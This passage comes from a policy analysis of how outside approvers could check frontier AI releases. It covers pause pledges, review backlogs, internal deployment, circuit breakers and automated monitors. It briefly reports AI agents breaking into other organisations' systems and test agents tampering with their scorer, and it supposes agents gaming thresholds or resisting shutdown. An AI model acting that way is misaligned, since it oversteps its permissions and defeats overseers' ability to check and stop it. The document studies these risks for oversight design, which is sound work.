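Anthropic's two promises closely match the refusal model. Both apply when q is low, either because no rival can release a similar system or because every rival that could is holding back. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, confirms that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but notes that it did not weaken any existing protection. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The company can therefore refuse in a close race, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to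 do so.

### The statements of September 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 September the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

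In Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, the leaders said that none of them could slow down alone. The short replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not go that far, but Amodei's plan largely supports the summary. Anthropic committed itself to only one of the plan's three steps, embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access. Another step, limiting the pace of progress, would need companies in democratic countries to agree, and some forms of agreement would need government support because of legal obstacles. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

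Amodei also wrote that if the democracies slowed down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is close to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the companies' statements were a bid to capture regulation or an election stunt. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies had already voluntarily paused training on new models for a short time in July, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their internal safeguards.

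### What the companies did next

Product releases continued after the September statements. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models on 9 November. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic did start working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow them in some form.

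On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

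Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. But Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Outsiders still cannot tell how much it slowed the company.

Anthropic's rule on using new models in its own research gives a clearer measure of competition's effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too. Some of the difference may come from caution about an untried rule, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment.

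On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal to limit how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. OpenAI would therefore give up nothing measurable if its rivals ignored it.

### How long a refusal can hold back a capability

In the model so far, a rival's release either happens or doesn't. In practice, a refusal often delays a capability until someone else catches up. Open-weight releases are a useful way to measure that delay, because once people can download an equivalent model, no approver can take it back.

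China has made freely downloadable models a centrepiece of its AI strategy, as the Center for American Progress notes, so the gap between Chinese and American developers gives a rough estimate of how long blocking an American model would delay the free release of similar abilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that gap at about six to seven months. If the gap stayed the same and Chinese companies kept publishing their weights, the delay would be about half a year.

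A rival with a closed model might release something similar sooner. Amodei has written that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. This suggests even the leading company may have only a few months before others catch up.

A broad refusal by American companies could last longer than their current lead over Chinese developers, because those developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and use similar training data. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from.

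This effect depends on most of the leading developers holding back together. If one American company refuses while four others release, Chinese developers can still learn from the four. The longer delay therefore supports a national rule, but gives a company little reason to refuse alone. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without China's agreement and probably keep its lead.

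Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches a different conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making superintelligent AI very safe would take many years of slower progress. A lead of 13 or 14 months would therefore not be enough, so he wants an international agreement. The two positions are compatible, because a lead of a few months could be long enough to test a model and repair vulnerable software, even if it were too short to solve the larger research problem.

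A short delay can also be worthwhile when a rival is certain to catch up. Suppose the expected harm is again 5, and the developer loses 1 in total from a three-month delay. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use the time to prevent more than a fifth of the harm. They would need access before everyone else, as approved organisations had with GPT-5.6.

### Rewards for restraint

The model includes only the losses from refusing, but restraint can also bring gains. Amodei calls this a race to the top. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has seen a similar effect with customers.

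This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about the practice's importance. Recruitment is also a stronger incentive for practices that require little sacrifice. A company may publish more safety research to attract staff, but it would need a much larger reward to give up its best product.

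Buyers can reward restraint or punish it. A hospital may prefer a supplier that tests its models for longer, but the Pentagon replaced Anthropic because it kept two restrictions. Investors may tolerate restraint better than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the training delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may not explain the rise.

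Liability changes the calculation more directly. If courts make a developer pay for the harm its own system causes, the developer avoids that payment by refusing, even if a rival releases a similar system. With the original numbers and an expected payment of ℓ, the developer refuses when q is below (4 + ℓ)/8. If ℓ = 2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If ℓ is more than 4, the developer refuses even when it is certain that its rival will go ahead.

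In practice, liability alone isn't enough. A victim may be unable to prove which of two similar models helped an attacker, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as opposing any weakening of liability but also rejecting the view that it is sufficient. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

An insurer could help by charging a developer a higher annual premium for a dangerous product, before any harm happens. But insurers can decline to cover the largest risks. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover only $60 million of the damage from a nuclear reactor accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added public money and capped the industry's liability. The cap helped companies build reactors but reduced the share of the potential harm they had to take into account.

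Another approach is to begin with measures that give rivals no advantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers first to publish who can stop a release and how long their systems take to build and check. One laboratory could do this alone without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. In the model's terms, V is small and R is close to zero. Publication would help rivals estimate q more accurately, though it would not stop a release by itself.

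### Pledges that take effect when rivals sign

A conditional pledge can remove much of the first mover's loss. Each developer promises to refuse certain releases once enough rivals have promised the same. Until then, it gives up nothing by signing. Once the pledge takes effect, each signatory has good reason to expect the others to hold back, so q falls.

The difficult choice is how many signatures to require. Requiring every developer to sign protects the signatories completely but lets the least willing developer block the agreement. Tech Trenches says Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same, but that the pledge "never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse.

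A lower requirement can work if the developers that don't sign are unlikely to release a similar system. Suppose there are five developers, and each non-signatory has a 40% chance of releasing one. With one non-signatory, q is 0.4, below the original threshold of 0.5, so the four signatories still prefer to refuse. With two, q rises to 0.64 and the pledge would collapse. It should therefore take effect at four signatures. If each non-signatory had a 60% chance of releasing, only a pledge with all five would hold.

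International treaties have used both kinds of condition. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 named countries, and three decades later it is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only eleven ratifications, provided that those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, less than sixteen months after countries signed it. An AI pledge could use a similar test based on computing power and take effect once the developers able to build the most dangerous systems had joined, even if many smaller companies stayed out.

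Conditional pledges among companies may also break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. This is one reason Amodei wants governments involved. Each signatory needs to know whether the others are keeping their word. Evaluators embedded in each company could check this, but they would need permission to tell its rivals if it broke the pledge.

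## Whether approval can keep up with fast decisions

Pledges, liability and rewards can make refusing easier, but an approver also needs time to decide. The time available depends on the decision. New models and updates arrive every few days or weeks. An emergency may leave only hours or minutes, as in June 2026, when Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to obey the government's directive. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can take many actions a minute once someone has started them.

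People can decide on each new model if there are enough reviewers, and on an emergency if they have prepared for it, but they can't decide on every action an agent takes. If an agent acts every two seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to understand one action, it would take 15 people to keep up with a single agent. The two parties therefore have to agree beforehand on what the agent may do and what will stop it.

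### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a review takes one team 30 days and a new version arrives every 10 days. Each month three versions arrive and the team finishes one, so the backlog grows by two. After 360 days, 24 versions are waiting, and the next one will wait about two years for its review to start. Three teams would just keep up. The number of teams needed is the length of a review divided by the interval between versions, rounded up.

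ifeng's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, allows a calculation with real figures. Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagship models in the 265 days to 22 September, or one every 19 days. Ten leading Chinese developers released at least 28 more, which brings the average interval to about six days.

| A new version arrives every | Teams needed if a review takes 30 days | Teams needed if a review takes 60 days |
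|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 2 | 4 |
| 10 days | 3 | 6 |
| 6 days | 5 | 10 |

A government could afford five or even ten teams. These figures leave out minor updates, which can also change what a model does, but many flagships need less than a full review. The journalist Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, points out that many releases repackage an earlier model at a lower price, and that the gap between wholly new flagships hardly changed during 2026 at either American company. Reviewers could deal quickly with a release once they had confirmed that it was a cheaper version of an approved model.

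Releases also come in clusters. Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. Three teams can handle one version every ten days only if the versions arrive evenly. If they arrive at random at the same average rate, the queue tends to keep growing, because the teams can't recover the time they spend idle between clusters. The average wait before a review starts is about eight days with four teams and about two with five.

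### How fast development is accelerating

The most detailed measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes their main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

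METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation could also make the estimate too low. Outsiders can't settle these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

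If the pace of progress doubles but Anthropic keeps releasing models at the same intervals, the number of reviews will stay the same, but each model will differ from the last by about twice as much, and reviewers will have more to examine in the same 30 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing is also becoming harder for the abilities that matter most to AI research. If new versions came every 5 days instead of every 10, and each review took 45 days instead of 30, the number of teams needed would rise from three to nine.

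Anthropic finished training new models before METR published its assessment of the earlier ones. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October.

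METR was not acting as an approver, and Anthropic did not have to wait for its findings. METR has some of the independence an approver would need. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. A second approver working at METR's pace would often judge a model that the developer had already replaced internally.

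### Models at work before anyone asks for approval

A model may have been helping with research for months before its developer asks for consent to release it. The Indian Express attributes the faster progress to Anthropic's unreleased models. According to ifeng, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February, 12% in May and 26% in August. Sullivan says it contributed to more than 90% of that work by August.

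Suppose a developer finishes a model in July, uses it to double the pace of its research, and asks in December for consent to release it. In those five months, the developer has done research that would previously have taken ten. If the second party refuses, the public doesn't get the model, but the developer keeps the research and any successor the model helped to build.

Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards keeping their best systems to themselves, possibly for as long as they are in use. A rule about releases would never apply to such a system, and an outside approver might not know it existed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who concedes that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories.

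Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up a board and a team to oversee internal deployment. They also recommend that companies tell selected government agencies about a system's abilities and safeguards before using it internally, though the agencies could not veto that use. Two-party authorisation would also require someone outside the company to approve it.

Requiring outside approval for all internal use would make the backlog much worse, because developers test many versions they never release. A narrower rule could cover only a model's first use in research meant to produce more capable models. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is too short for a 30-day review, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would leave enough time.

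### Two published clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for each new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team set in advance.

They see no reason why checking must always be faster than building. They worry about what they call review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. Each developer would therefore also publish a rule on what reviewers must finish before it takes the next major step.

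Reviews can lag behind development even when there is no backlog. Suppose a developer builds a new model every 45 days and each review takes 90 days. Two review teams can keep up, so no queue forms. But by the time reviewers report on one model, the developer has finished two more. Adding teams wouldn't fix this because each review would still take 90 days. The findings can affect the next model only if the developer waits for them.

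Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, whose engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May that the company didn't understand until July. They cite this two-month delay as evidence that such intervals are worth recording, not as a typical figure.

A developer could manipulate both clocks, for instance by starting the first late or defining the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with access to the raw logs to run the clocks. They acknowledge that a review can finish on time and still be wrong. They would make a pause binding only once enough developers had signed up. Their case draws on fifty older checks on power, which they describe as principles and not proof. Three of the four researchers develop tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if the idea spreads.

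### Approving a class of actions in advance

Standing consent saves time because the second party decides in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it with a power of attorney, which is granted in writing to a named person, within limits, and can be revoked. They would give every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

A developer can change a model greatly through small updates that each stay within the limits. Suppose standing consent covers any update that raises a model's score on a test of hacking ability by no more than 5%. Ten such updates could together raise the score by 63%. The parties can prevent this by comparing each update with the version that the second party last examined, instead of with the previous update. It is harder to guard against a danger that nobody thought to measure when writing the limits.

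Early consent also removes later chances to object. Fitting the Thor missiles with their warheads did this by cutting preparation from 57 hours to 15 minutes. An expiry date on consent restores one of those chances, but only if the second party reviews the system again before renewing.

### When the second party doesn't answer

If silence counts as refusal, as it does under the MONITOR Act, the developer has a reason to submit complete evidence early. But a reviewer can then block a release without explaining why, and inaction can be deadly, as it was when UN officers delayed air support at Srebrenica.

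Waiting also loses business in a fast market. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports figures from Vercel, a company whose service connects software teams to AI models. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch, and Vercel puts the model's half-life at about six weeks. If rivals' launches halve demand for a model every six weeks, whether or not it is on sale, a 30-day delay loses about 39% of its total use. The loss would be smaller if rivals had to wait too, and hospitals or banks probably change models less readily than software teams.

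If silence counts as approval after a deadline, as under the American AI Security Act, the developer can gain by submitting more than the reviewers can handle. With a new version every 10 days and a 30-day deadline, a single team would examine one version in three, and the rest would be approved unexamined. In the earlier worked example, an independent second reviewer cuts the share of dangerous systems released from 20% to 4%. If the second reviewer sees only a third of them, the share falls only to 14.7%. No backlog would be visible, because every version would be approved on time. Reviewers could limit the damage by examining the versions that look most dangerous.

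### Acting first and asking afterwards

In an emergency, one party could act at once and ask the other to confirm later. This works best for stopping a system, because the developer can usually restart it after a false alarm. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

Seeking approval afterwards works badly for releasing a model, even if the developer keeps the weights. Customers may already depend on the service, and refusing after launch would then do more damage than refusing before it. The second party may therefore confirm a decision that it would have rejected if asked first. If defenders urgently need a model, the developer could give a few of them immediate access to a hosted version that shuts off after 72 hours unless the second party agrees to continue.

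### Stops agreed in advance

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. The New York Stock Exchange adopted them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, normally halts trading across the United States for 15 minutes. A 13% fall does the same, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

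A pause can be useful even when it is too short for people to deliberate. During a sudden fall in share prices in May 2010, an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced stock-trading halts at 5% and 7%. Many observers thought traders rushed to sell after the first halt because they feared being trapped by the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

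An AI circuit breaker might cut off an agent's network access as soon as the agent contacts a computer outside an approved list. Broader dangers are harder to guard against because, while a stock exchange can watch a single price index, nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI system is. Unlike a share price, a capable agent might also work out where the threshold lies and stay just below it.

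The parties must also decide how the system restarts. An exchange reopens automatically after 15 minutes, but an agent that has broken into another company's network should stay off until someone has found out why. An agreement could let either party stop the system alone but require both to approve the restart.

### Systems that act faster than people can respond

A circuit breaker works only after something measurable has gone wrong. A second AI system could instead check every action before it takes effect. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the checker catches 99 of those and misses one. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, it produces about 1,000 false alarms. A person spending five minutes on each would need 83 hours to clear them, and someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

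The agent might also interfere with the checker, as OpenAI's test agents did with the program that scored them. If the developer can change the checker's settings alone, it can decide what the checker allows, and the second party's approval means little. With an automated checker, the human decision comes when the two parties approve the checker and its settings, so both would have to approve any later change.

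Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that letting a system act faster than people can respond is itself a decision to give away control. They class it with decisions that nobody can undo, and say it should not happen unless two keyholders approve it beforehand. But their example is the missile crew, and they don't specify that an outsider should hold the second key. If two of the developer's employees held the keys, the arrangement would be only a two-person rule, not two-party authorisation.

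They also acknowledge that their proposals depend on technical controls, such as monitoring and reliable shutdown, which they assume but do not provide. An approver's authority is no use against a system that resists shutdown or does its damage before anyone reacts. Elsewhere, they ask developers to show that someone has used or tested each way of stopping a system under independent observation. A second approver could withhold consent to deployment until it has watched the shutdown work on a running agent.
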